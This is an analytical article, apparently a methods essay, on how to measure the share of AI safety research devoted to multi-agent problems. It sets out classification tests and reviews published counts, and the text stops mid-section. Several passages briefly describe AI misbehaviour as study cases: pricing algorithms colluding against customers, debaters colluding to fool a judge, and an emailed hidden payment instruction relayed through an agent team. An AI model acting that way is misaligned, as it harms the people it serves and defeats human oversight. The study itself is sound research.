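# Measuring the share of AI safety papers and funding devoted to multi-agent problems, 2020 to 2026

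## What is being counted, and why

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Since 2020, several researchers have argued that the field spends most of its effort on making one AI system safe for one user or developer, and neglects the problems that arise when many AI systems, acting for many people, interact. Their argument is partly a judgment about what matters, but it also includes a factual claim about where papers, researchers and grants go, which a count can test. The result of that count depends a lot on how "multi-agent" problems are defined, so the definition has to come first.

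### One agent and two agents

Two bicycle makers, for example, might buy aluminium tubing from the same mill, and each might leave its purchasing to an AI system that tracks stock, writes to suppliers and places orders within a budget. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a task or goal, so both purchasing systems are agents. A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, so each company is the principal of its own agent. If the mill offers a discount on a joint order, the two agents might bargain over how to split the tubing and the bill.

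*Single-agent alignment* is work on making one AI system behave as its principal or developer intends. At the first company, it would cover whether the agent considers cheap tubing a good purchase even though it cracks, and whether the agent stops when the purchasing manager tells it to.

Even if this work succeeds completely at both companies, things can still go wrong between their agents. Each agent may hold out for the larger part of the discount until the mill's offer lapses, and then both companies pay full price. One agent may have a better offer elsewhere but no way to prove it, so the other dismisses the claim as a bluff. Or the two may go beyond buying tubing together and also fix the retail price of bicycles, so that customers pay more. *Multi-agent safety* is work on harms like these, which arise from interaction among several AI systems. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks sorts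 them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir compares a newly deployed AI system to a child starting school. Single-agent work is like keeping the child well behaved in a class of one, and multi-agent work is like managing the child in a class of thirty. Akbir also argues that the presence of other agents makes single-agent problems harder. A developer looking for inputs that make a system misbehave must search over the behaviour of other agents as well as states of the world. A paper about that kind of search belongs to both single-agent alignment and multi-agent safety, so it is hard to assign to only one category.

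### Humans and AI systems, one or many

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines twenty-nine directions of technical research for their possible use in preventing human extinction. It also provides a vocabulary for problems involving multiple people or AI systems. It calls the relation between people and AI systems *delegation* and classifies it by the number of people and the number of AI systems, in that order.

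| Delegation | In the purchasing example | Research directions in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One company directs one purchasing agent | 12, among them learning a user's preferences |
| Single/multi | One company runs a fleet of purchasing agents | 8, among them making messages between machines readable to people |
| Multi/single | Both companies share one purchasing system | 5, among them finding plans that people who disagree can all accept |
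| Multi/multi | Each company has its own agent, and the agents bargain | 4, among them criteria for when a developer needs outside oversight |

Both human stakeholders and AI systems, the two sides of the grid, need a rule for telling one from many. A company counts as a single human stakeholder if it is united and organised enough that an AI system could model it as one person; Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. They count computing units as separate AI systems if the connections are fast within each unit but only slow between units. A purchasing program spread over a bank of tightly linked servers would be one system, while copies of it in forty warehouses that exchange short messages would be forty systems.

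Critch and Krueger look beyond single/single delegation because of what they call the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, outsiders will want to own it or share control of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, so the system will have several stakeholders. The number of systems will also grow, because the creators have a commercial motive to sell copies and rival groups have a motive to reproduce what they see.

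Critch and Krueger consider both sides of whether researchers need to prepare for this in advance. An optimist could cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. People may manage a world of many AI systems through ordinary politics in the same way. A pessimist could cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from trading algorithms that competing firms ran in the same market. Critch and Krueger decline to predict who will be right. They recommend early technical work on multi/multi delegation as a precaution and call this recommendation a value judgement.

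### The proposal for cooperative AI

Two other research agendas from 2020 covered related topics. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out research in January on avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) followed in December as a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

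Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to treat cooperation as a problem in its own right. They used the name *cooperative AI* for research that helps individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare, and organised it around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. The purchasing agents would need all four to get their discount reliably. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI from alignment, which concerns "vertical" coordination between a principal and the agent that serves it. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. It takes each agent's preferences as given, so giving the purchasing agent the right aims falls largely outside it. Cooperative AI also differs from multi-agent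 safety. It includes tools such as machine translation that help people cooperate with each other, and Dafoe and colleagues treat collusion, a central worry of multi-agent safety, as a possible side effect of success in cooperative AI.

### The claim and its evidence in 2020

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger wrote that "much of the technical research to date" cited as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI "has been focussed primarily on single/single delegation". Dafoe and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that human-machine interaction and alignment "relatively underprioritize problems of bargaining, credible communication, trust, and commitment".

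These claims are different, though easily confused. Critch and Krueger's is about the number of humans and AI systems that researchers consider, and they say they are not arguing for any order of priority among their twenty-nine directions. Dafoe and colleagues name particular topics, and "underprioritize" implies that those topics deserve higher priority.

Neither statement was based on a count of safety research. Critch and Krueger support theirs with a review of five earlier research agendas, published between 2014 and 2018. On their reading, four of the five "do not directly address alignment or delegation for AI systems serving multiple stakeholders". The exception is a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and others, which has a section on law and ethics. Four out of five is a weak measurement because an agenda is a plan, and researchers may go on to do something else. Critch and Krueger also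 picked these agendas for sharing themes with ARCHES, which is sensible for a further reading list but makes them a poor sample. And their remark concerns only the number of people an AI system serves, so an agenda could pass or fail that test however many AI systems it dealt with.

Dafoe and colleagues collected figures on a different question. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the parties' interests coincide, partly conflict or conflict outright, then looked at which of these papers other fields cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on outright conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. These figures are useful evidence about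 the mix of topics within multi-agent research, but they exclude single-agent papers, so they cannot show how attention is divided between single-agent and multi-agent work. They are also not specific to safety.

Later versions of the claim were similar and added little evidence. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a follow-up to ARCHES, Critch describes progress in alignment as "usually focused on 'single/single' interactions" and rates the neglect of ten research areas numerically, calling the ratings "entirely subjective". Dafoe and five co-authors repeated the complaint in a 2021 comment in *Nature*. Its opening, reprinted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, describes AI research as "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism" and cites introductory textbooks as proof. This claim concerns AI research as a whole, and textbooks only show what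 teachers think beginners need.

Some similar-sounding claims do not depend on a count. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *What is Cooperative AI?* aims to teach students why alignment "may not be enough" to make AI systems safe among other agents. Akbir likewise argues that a complementary set of problems would remain if researchers solved single-agent alignment. Both could be right even if half of all safety papers were about multi-agent problems. But claims that use "primarily", "usually" or "relatively underprioritize" are about quantity, so a count could contradict them.

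### The share as a fraction

The quantity in dispute, over any given period, is

share = multi-agent safety items ÷ all AI safety items.

Three choices fix its value: what goes on top, what goes below, and whether the items are papers, people or money.

ARCHES shows how much the share depends on what the numerator includes. Of its 29 research directions, 12 (41%) involve several AI systems and 9 (31%) involve several human stakeholders. Counting directions that involve several of either gives 17 (59%), while counting only those that involve several of both gives 4 (14%). These percentages don't estimate the state of the field, because Critch and Krueger chose their directions partly for variety. The definition of multi-agent safety above corresponds to the 41%, since it requires several AI systems, however many people they serve. That figure also depends on how one classifies borderline directions.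 For example, ARCHES puts a direction on games between programs that can read each other's source code under single/single delegation. Counting it as involving several AI systems would raise the share from 41% to 45%.

A low multi-agent share would not by itself prove Critch and Krueger right, because some work is neither multi-agent nor single/single. An example is work on one AI system that serves people with conflicting aims, such as the shared purchasing system in the table. Testing their statement directly would require counting the single/single work too.

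The denominator, meaning everything counted as AI safety, is no more settled than the numerator. Critch uses "AI safety" for getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, from accidents with self-driving cars to superintelligence, and treats preventing human extinction as one special case. Forty multi-agent safety papers would be 10% of a field of 400 papers but 2% of a field of 2,000. Wherever the boundary is drawn, everything in the numerator must also be in the denominator, or the result is not a share. This mistake is easiest to make with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in a shared environment. The field is large, but Critch thinks most contributions to it do little for existential safety, because companies are likely to use them to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Counting all of it in the numerator while keeping a narrow list of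 safety papers in the denominator would produce a large and meaningless number.

The share devoted to multi-agent safety depends on whether we count papers, people or money. If a theorist writes four papers on bargaining between agents in a year, while a team of ten spends the same year and a large computing budget on one paper about the inner workings of a single model, multi-agent safety has 80% of the papers, 9% of the people and an even smaller share of the money. Papers are the easiest to count because they are public and their abstracts describe their topics. The number of people is a closer measure of focus, but many researchers divide their time, so counting them requires estimates in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. Money is the hardest to count because a grant to an institute may cover bargaining theory, interpretability and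 rent, and the funder may never publish the split.

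## Which papers count as multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety, defined as work on harms that arise from interaction among several AI systems, clearly covers the two purchasing agents that fail to agree on a discount. But anyone sorting thousands of papers will soon find some that the definition doesn't clearly include or exclude. Two language models may argue in front of a judge so that a developer can check its own product. An economist may find that pricing software has raised petrol prices and never mention AI safety. The person counting should set rules for such papers in advance, because deciding case by case can easily produce the share they expected.

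Searching for the word "multi-agent" doesn't settle which papers count, because the word can appear in the title of work on making a single chatbot safe. *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a talk Jaques gave at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that chatbots still give out bomb instructions because safety training treats the user as a fixed environment, although real users adapt to what the model does. Jaques uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to find attacks on a single language model and make it resist them.

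Papers that experiment on only one model can also count as multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends less simulation of classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and more testing of particular properties of an agent, such as whether it keeps a commitment against its own interests. A conference version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, separates properties that researchers can observe in one agent alone from those that appear only among other agents.

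### Four tests

A counter can ask four questions about each paper.

1. Several systems: does the paper's problem or its method include at least two AI systems that affect each other?
2. Several principals: do the AI systems serve at least two people or organisations whose aims may conflict?
3. Interaction harm: could the harm still happen if every AI system involved were safe when running alone?
4. Safety aim: do the title, abstract or introduction give preventing harm from AI as a reason for the work?

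The several-systems test is the crudest. For example, Jaques's work passes it because her method trains systems against each other, even though the problem she studies concerns one chatbot.

The several-principals test needs two conventions. First, a developer and a user should not count as two principals. They sometimes want different things, as when a user asks for bomb instructions, but counting them separately would make nearly every paper on getting chatbots to refuse requests a paper about several principals. Second, players in games and simulations often act for nobody, so each player with its own reward can count as having its own principal, and players who share a reward can count as having the same one.

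For the interaction-harm test, a system is safe alone if, with no other AI system around, it does what its principal wants and hurts nobody. Both purchasing agents could meet that standard and still let the mill's discount lapse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets its scope with a similar rule. It leaves out any risk that "could arise in essentially the same way" with a single AI system, and therefore leaves out alignment.

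Applying Hammond and colleagues' scope rule means imagining the other systems removed, while the interaction-harm test keeps them and assumes that each is safe. The two usually agree, but they can differ when a criminal splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and gives each part to a different model. The harm happens even though every model is safe alone, so a paper on this passes the interaction-harm test. Someone could object that it fails the scope rule, because the criminal might give the same parts to one model in separate chats. However, Hammond and colleagues include a case study of safe models that together defeat safeguards, so they evidently interpret their rule broadly.

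The safety-aim test is based only on the title, abstract and introduction, so that two counters read the same pages. Safety must be the purpose of the work, and a possible use mentioned in passing isn't enough. Security work passes if it aims to prevent harm that would come through the behaviour of an AI system. The test is easy to apply, but it favours authors who use the vocabulary of AI safety over those who do equally useful work without it.

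### Seven hard cases

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents over 80 test scenarios for groups of learning agents. Researchers train agents in a game, then test them in the same game among unfamiliar players. In one game, the players harvest apples, and a patch stops growing back once somebody picks its last apple.

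Melting Pot has two to sixteen players per game, each with its own reward, so it passes the tests for several systems and several principals. It also passes the interaction-harm test, since agents that do exactly what they are rewarded for can strip the orchard bare. It fails the safety-aim test because Leibo and colleagues want a benchmark for generalisation, meaning performance in situations that the agents did not meet in training. They mention AI safety only when discussing secondary measures, where they suggest checking whether the trained agents leave the other players worse off. A counter who read the whole paper and accepted possible uses would pass it on the safety-aim test too.

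Papers that use Melting Pot need to be classified individually. The second edition, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), keeps the emphasis on unfamiliar social situations. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests a way for agents to share information, uses four Melting Pot games but removes the unfamiliar players. It also adds the players' rewards into one total, so the agents no longer represent several principals.

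*Safe Pareto improvements.* In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. They may be unable to agree on an outcome in advance because each expects to win. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement to play a different game with the same structure. Every outcome of the new game is at least as good for both drivers as the matching outcome of the original, and at least one outcome is better.

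Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which two drivers change every payoff *v* in their game to 0.5*v* + 2.5 by committing in advance to coordinate their moves and pay each other. A crash then costs each driver 2 instead of 9. A driver who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1, and the daring driver still gets 5. Since the game's structure is unchanged, they should play the new game as they would have played the old one, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

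The result passes the several-principals and interaction-harm tests, the latter because two sensible drivers can still crash. But in their abstract and introduction, Sauerberg and Oesterheld write about "players" and mention neither AI systems nor a safety aim. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) treats the same idea, with players called Alice and Bob. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies it to players who choose computer programs to act for them, and this version does pass the several-systems test. Hammond and colleagues, who include Oesterheld, cite an earlier paper on safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce conflict between AI agents. So safety researchers use the idea even where its authors don't describe it as safety work, and anyone counting papers has to decide which of these facts matters.

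*Structural risk* is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and relations among actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse. An example is gradual disempowerment, the subject of a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe it as AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence until people lose control.

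A paper on people losing influence as AI spreads involves many systems and many principals, and it has a safety aim. Whether it passes the interaction-harm test depends on the mechanism. It passes if people lose influence because AI agents compete with one another. If they lose it because firms replace staff with software, the competition is between firms, and the AI systems may never interact. Two careful counters could therefore classify the same paper differently.

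In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge, who may be less capable than either of them. Proponents hope the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

Hammond and colleagues call safety proposals such as debate "implicitly multi-agent". Debate passes the several-systems and safety-aim tests, but it has only one principal, the developer. It also fails the interaction-harm test, because the danger is that a single system misleads its overseer. If that system were honest on its own, its opponent would have nothing to expose. A paper on debaters that behave well alone but collude to fool the judge would pass the interaction-harm test.

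Pluralistic alignment means aligning an AI system with many people who hold different values. For instance, a developer might use something like voting to decide how a chatbot should answer a question its users disagree on. This work has several principals and a safety aim, but it involves only one AI system, so no harm can come from interaction between systems.

In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts their prices to market conditions, including competitors' prices. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. They take this as strong evidence that the pricing algorithms learned to collude.

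Each algorithm earns its owner more, as intended, and drivers pay more because of the algorithms' combined effect. This case passes the tests for several systems, several principals and interaction harm. But economists usually treat such findings as a question of competition policy, and a paper that does so fails the safety-aim test.

An attack on one agent can spread through a company's agent team. Suppose one agent reads email and another pays invoices. An attacker hides a payment instruction in an email, the first agent passes it on as an ordinary task, and the second pays because the request came from another agent on the team. Casper and Mindermann include weakest-link vulnerabilities and cascading failures among the problems of agent teams that serve a single user.

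Research on this involves several systems and has a safety aim, but it has only one principal, since no agent is supposed to act for the attacker. It passes the interaction-harm test if each agent would be harmless alone, as in the example. A paper on an attack that works just as well against a single agent would fail the test, even if its experiment used a team of agents.

| Case | Several systems | Several principals | Interaction harm | Safety aim |
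|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe Pareto improvements (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Debate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pluralistic alignment of one model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collusion between pricing algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Security of one company's agent team | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

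Four or five of the seven cases pass each test, but no two tests have the same set of passing cases, and no case passes all four tests. The tests are about equally strict on these cases, and their results differ because they measure different things. Only the agent team clearly passes both the interaction-harm and safety-aim tests. The seven cases are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often the results would differ for ordinary papers.

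### Three types of failure as a rule

Another option is to sort papers by what goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

- Miscoordination happens when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
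- Conflict happens when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. In one experiment that the report describes, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse of the resource only 54% of the time.
- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as between the petrol stations' algorithms.

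Hammond and colleagues designed these types to describe risks, and the types are too broad to use alone as a rule for counting papers. Much of the research on cooperation in AI concerns agents with identical objectives. Hammond and colleagues say that its usual motive is practical, since a group of agents that each make their own decisions can be more convenient or cheaper to run than one central controller. *CoDreamer* would count as work on miscoordination. The definition of conflict is also broad. It covers lawsuits, wars and overfishing, and would include Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example of the drivers along with much other game theory.

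The failure types also leave out cases that most people would want to include. Hammond and colleagues illustrate their report with thirteen case studies. They label five as conflict, two as collusion and one as miscoordination, and give the other five no failure type. Those five include the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Krueger had used as their warning about many interacting systems, and attacks that spread from one language-model agent to the next.

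The reason is that the three types describe agents that competently pursue their objectives, whereas these five cases mostly involve agents that are incompetent or vulnerable. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases with a separate list of seven risk factors:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- commitment and trust
- emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack)
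- multi-agent security

Anyone using their report to count papers should therefore include a paper that fits either a failure type or a risk factor. Counting by failure types alone would exclude most work on the security of agent teams, the only hard case that clearly passes both the interaction-harm and safety-aim tests.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad rule

Since no single test is adequate, it's better to combine them and report more than one count.

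- Narrow rule: the paper passes all four tests.
- Middle rule: the paper passes the tests for several systems, interaction harm and safety aim. The number of principals doesn't matter.
- Broad rule: the paper passes the safety-aim test and at least one of the tests for several systems and several principals.

The narrow, middle and broad rules are nested, with each including every paper that meets the one before, so the count cannot fall as the rule broadens. The middle rule follows the definition of multi-agent safety. The narrow rule comes closest to what Dafoe and colleagues thought was underprioritised, namely bargaining, trust and commitment among parties with different interests. The broad rule covers roughly everything outside the single/single cell of Critch and Krueger's grid, so it is the one for testing their claim that research focuses "primarily" on single/single delegation.

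Two people should each read a paper's title, abstract and introduction and answer the four questions independently. A third person can settle the papers on which they disagree. An answer of "disputed" or "unsure" counts as a no, but the readers should record it and later calculate how much the share would rise if all such answers became a yes. This will show how many papers' classifications depend on judgement in the interaction-harm test, though it won't remove that judgement.

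| Case | Failure type | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Miscoordination and conflict | Out | Out | Out |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Conflict | Out | Out | Out |
| Gradual disempowerment | Conflict, if AI agents compete | Out | Out | In |
| Debate | None, unless the debaters collude | Out | Out | In |
| Pluralistic alignment of one model | None | Out | Out | In |
| Collusion between pricing algorithms | Collusion | Out | Out | Out |
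| Security of one company's agent team | None | Out | In | In |

None of the seven counts under the narrow rule, one counts under the middle rule and four count under the broad rule. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* meets the narrow rule because it concerns catastrophic failures of cooperation "even among aligned AI agents", although some of its proposed tests would involve only one agent. Jaques's talk meets only the broad rule.

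All three rules require a safety aim, which excludes Melting Pot and the petrol study, even though both could help researchers prevent harm between AI systems. Counting multi-agent papers without a safety aim would require counting single-agent papers without one too, and the denominator would then include much of ordinary machine learning. It is better to list papers like Melting Pot separately as related work and leave them out of the share.

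### How the Singapore Consensus files the same work

These rules assume that someone checks each paper for signs of multi-agent work. Counting papers by taxonomy heading can give badly wrong results, because many AI safety taxonomies are organised around something else. The Singapore Consensus, for example, treats multi-agent problems as important but spreads them widely across its headings. It was published in July 2026 with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. Its main report sorts research into four areas: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society.

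Casper and Mindermann place work that would meet the broad rule in all four areas. Risk assessment includes the study of risks from interactions among AI systems and people, in the section on system safety, and gradual disempowerment, in the section on loss of control. Development includes pluralistic alignment, in the section on specifying what a system should do, and adversarial testing of several agents together, in the section on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Control includes debate. Resilience includes monitoring groups of agents for coordinated misuse, as well as identity credentials, reputation systems and contracts for agents.

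Only one section, "Trustworthy multi-agent interaction", has "multi-agent" in its title, and even this combines two kinds of problem. The first kind arises in teams of agents that serve a single user, and includes unsafe delegation and failures that spread. The second arises when agents that serve different users interact strategically and need to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. Because the two kinds differ in the number of principals, papers on the first could meet the middle rule at most, while papers on the second could meet the narrow one.

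Of the main report's 21 lowest-level sections, one (5%) has "multi-agent" in its title, but at least eight (38%) contain some work that would meet the broad rule. Sections aren't papers, so neither percentage estimates the share of research. But the gap suggests that putting each paper in exactly one category would undercount multi-agent work. A debate paper would go under control and a paper on agent identity under resilience, so the multi-agent category would contain only papers not assigned elsewhere. Similarly, a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents lists "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of its ten principles, but its advice on testing before deployment and on resisting attacks also covers agents that interact.

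Casper and Mindermann arrange research by the stage at which somebody would use it, which suits readers who build or regulate AI systems. Multi-agent problems come up at every stage.

The scope of the Consensus creates another difficulty. Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research, including some work on structural risk. They also exclude narrow AI systems such as self-driving cars, and so would exclude the petrol stations' algorithms. Yet their section on red-teaming explains multi-agent failure with the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but is unsafe among other self-driving cars. Anyone counting papers strictly by their scope would have to reject a paper reporting that failure.

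## What the share is a share of

The multi-agent share also depends on its denominator, all AI safety papers, and no official list of those exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, found no widely accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, staff tested the definition on real articles and revised it several times.

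Other people who have counted safety papers also wrote their own definitions, and the results differ a lot. The clearest evidence comes from two studies of largely the same conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examines how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. Its broad definition of safety includes robustness (working reliably under unusual conditions) and methods for explaining what a model does. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines how far safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Its narrower definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

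Silva and Oduro's data included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Under the narrower definition, only 27.3% of these were safety papers, while 31.0% were about reliability, 32.1% were general machine learning and 9.6% were ethics. If, for example, 20 of the 1,882 papers were about multi-agent safety and both teams classed all 20 as safety, they would be 1.1% of the broader set but 3.9% of the roughly 514 papers that both teams call safety.

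Neither team made a mistake. Many researchers regard robustness as part of safety, and Silva and Oduro say that readers who agree can add their reliability papers back in. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A significant portion of the papers in the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) are about safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop a system from doing dangerous things while it learns. Silva and Oduro classify some of this work, on cautious learning methods, as general machine learning.

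### Five studies and their categories

Two older studies are now mostly of historical interest. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three databases for work published from 1985 to 2019, using thirteen queries on topics from reward hacking to AI ethics, policy and privacy. The results were very broad. Over 900 of the papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword and over 1,000 had "decision trees", both older techniques that few people now associate with AI safety.

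Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, did not start from search terms. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which has a map of science that groups papers by who cites whom. Toner and Acharya looked for groups related to three areas:

- robustness
- interpretability, which tries to make the inner workings of a model understandable
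- reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it

They found eight such groups. They also warned that the three areas do not cover all of AI safety, which they called a ["fuzzy catch-all"].

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI, mainly language models, and only research from five companies and six American universities. It classes 1,178 (12%) of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research. Its definition of that research includes bias, privacy, policy and what happens after a company releases a product.

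| Study | Where the papers came from | Safety papers | Category for multi-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three databases, 1985–2019 | Over 3,000, including ethics and policy | None |
| Toner and Acharya | Map of papers linked by citations | Eight groups of papers | None |
| Strauss and colleagues | Eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178, including bias, privacy and policy | Shared with work on single agents |
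| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | None |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Yes, with 19 papers |

Of the five studies, only Silva and Oduro's gives a multi-agent share directly. They assigned each of their 2,182 safety papers to one main topic, and 19 (0.9%) to "multi-agent safety". This figure mostly describes recent work, since 85% of the safety papers are from 2024 and 2025. The same 19 papers are 0.3% of their safety and ethics papers combined, and 0.03% of all the papers they screened. But using a broader denominator also requires searching the added papers for multi-agent work. For example, work on pluralistic alignment might be among their ethics papers, for which they had no multi-agent category.

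Some multi-agent work is probably also elsewhere in their safety papers. Work on debate would fit among the 113 papers on scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The 422 papers on red-teaming could include attacks that spread through a company's agent team. The 0.9% is therefore closer to a count under the middle rule, with some papers missing, than to a count under the broad rule, which would include debate and pluralistic alignment.

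Strauss and colleagues have a category called "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", which covers both "single-agent autonomy and multi-agent interactions". It would include a paper on one agent that deletes its owner's files and a paper on two purchasing agents that fail to agree on a discount, so it can't be used to measure the share of papers on multi-agent problems alone. They describe research on agentic safety as "notably absent" from the company papers. If even the combined category was that small, the companies probably published very little on multi-agent safety before March 2025.

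The other three studies have no category for multi-agent papers. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword into safety, ethics or a mixture of the two. A paper on collusion between pricing algorithms could be in any of these groups, or in none. Juric and colleagues would have found such a paper only if it matched one of their queries, such as "AI safety" or "AI governance". Toner and Acharya's robustness area includes systems that fail in settings unlike those they were trained in, so it could include the self-driving car that is safe only among human drivers. Papers on bargaining tend to cite game theory, so they are less likely to appear in Toner and Acharya's eight groups.

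A definition can also implicitly exclude multi-agent work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines safe AI development in terms of large-scale misuse and accident risks, which leaves out structural risk.

### What keywords miss

A keyword search finds only papers that use the expected words. The safety search terms that Roytburg and Miller list in the 2025 preprint of *Mind the Gap!* include "agentic AI", "AI arms race" and "multipolar dynamics", but not "multi-agent", "cooperation", "collusion" or "bargaining". The following abstract would describe multi-agent safety research but match none of the listed terms: "Two purchasing agents often fail to agree on a discount. We propose a protocol that prevents this."

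The list also has "testing" and "validation", which appear in all sorts of papers. To address this, Roytburg and Miller had a language model read every paper that matched a keyword and reject the irrelevant ones, which reduced 11,831 papers to 6,442. But the model was not given the papers that matched no keyword, so it could not recover the purchasing paper.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 known safety papers, and the keywords caught 68. However, they took those papers from the same surveys they used to choose the keywords. If the surveys barely cover multi-agent problems, the keywords and the test papers will barely cover them either, and the score will still be high.

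Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They left out research on verifying AI systems because they could not find a query with clean enough results. A count can therefore miss a topic that has no distinctive vocabulary, even if there is a lot of work on it. Multi-agent safety could be missed this way because "multi-agent" is also a common term in robotics and ordinary machine learning.

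Grouping papers by citations avoids part of the problem. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, an analysis of research on trustworthy AI, used this method and found relevant papers that contained none of the search terms. Silva and Oduro instead had a language model read all 69,290 titles and abstracts. They point out that the meaning of a word depends on context. "Alignment," for example, can refer to human values or to lining up two images. Reading every title and abstract is the better approach for multi-agent safety because so much of the relevant work uses the vocabulary of economics or security.

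### What single labels and venues do

Silva and Oduro's topic counts, and those of Strauss and colleagues, use *single-label classification*, which assigns each paper exactly one main category. How much this understates a topic's share depends on how papers that cover more than one topic are classified. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 safety papers are about multi-agent problems, a true share of 6%, and that 40 of the 60 are also about red-teaming, oversight or some other established topic. If the classifier assigns half of those 40 to the other topics, the measured share is 4%. If it assigns all 40 to the other topics, the measured share is 2%.

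Silva and Oduro's classifier could also record a second topic for each paper, but their published table uses only the first. Anyone with the full data could count the papers that have multi-agent safety as either topic. This would show, with little work, how much of the low figure is due to the labelling.

The share also depends on which venues are counted. Suppose the large conferences publish 2,000 safety papers, of which 20 (1%) are about multi-agent safety. A specialist workshop publishes another 100, of which 40 are. Including the workshop raises the share to 2.9% (60 of 2,100).

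Neither of the two conference studies includes AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Silva and Oduro also leave out workshops, journals and preprints. Roytburg and Miller include some workshop papers but no preprints, partly because preprints often appear later at conferences and would be counted twice.

A lot of safety research never reaches a conference. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on alignment, but only 707 alignment preprints. Critch's follow-up to ARCHES was also a forum post. Including forum posts might not raise the multi-agent share, since the forum also has a lot of work on single systems, and it would make a short post count as much as a year-long experiment.

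### When the classifier makes mistakes

Any classifier, human or machine, puts some papers in the wrong place. For a rare category, even a low error rate can distort the count badly. Two numbers describe the errors:
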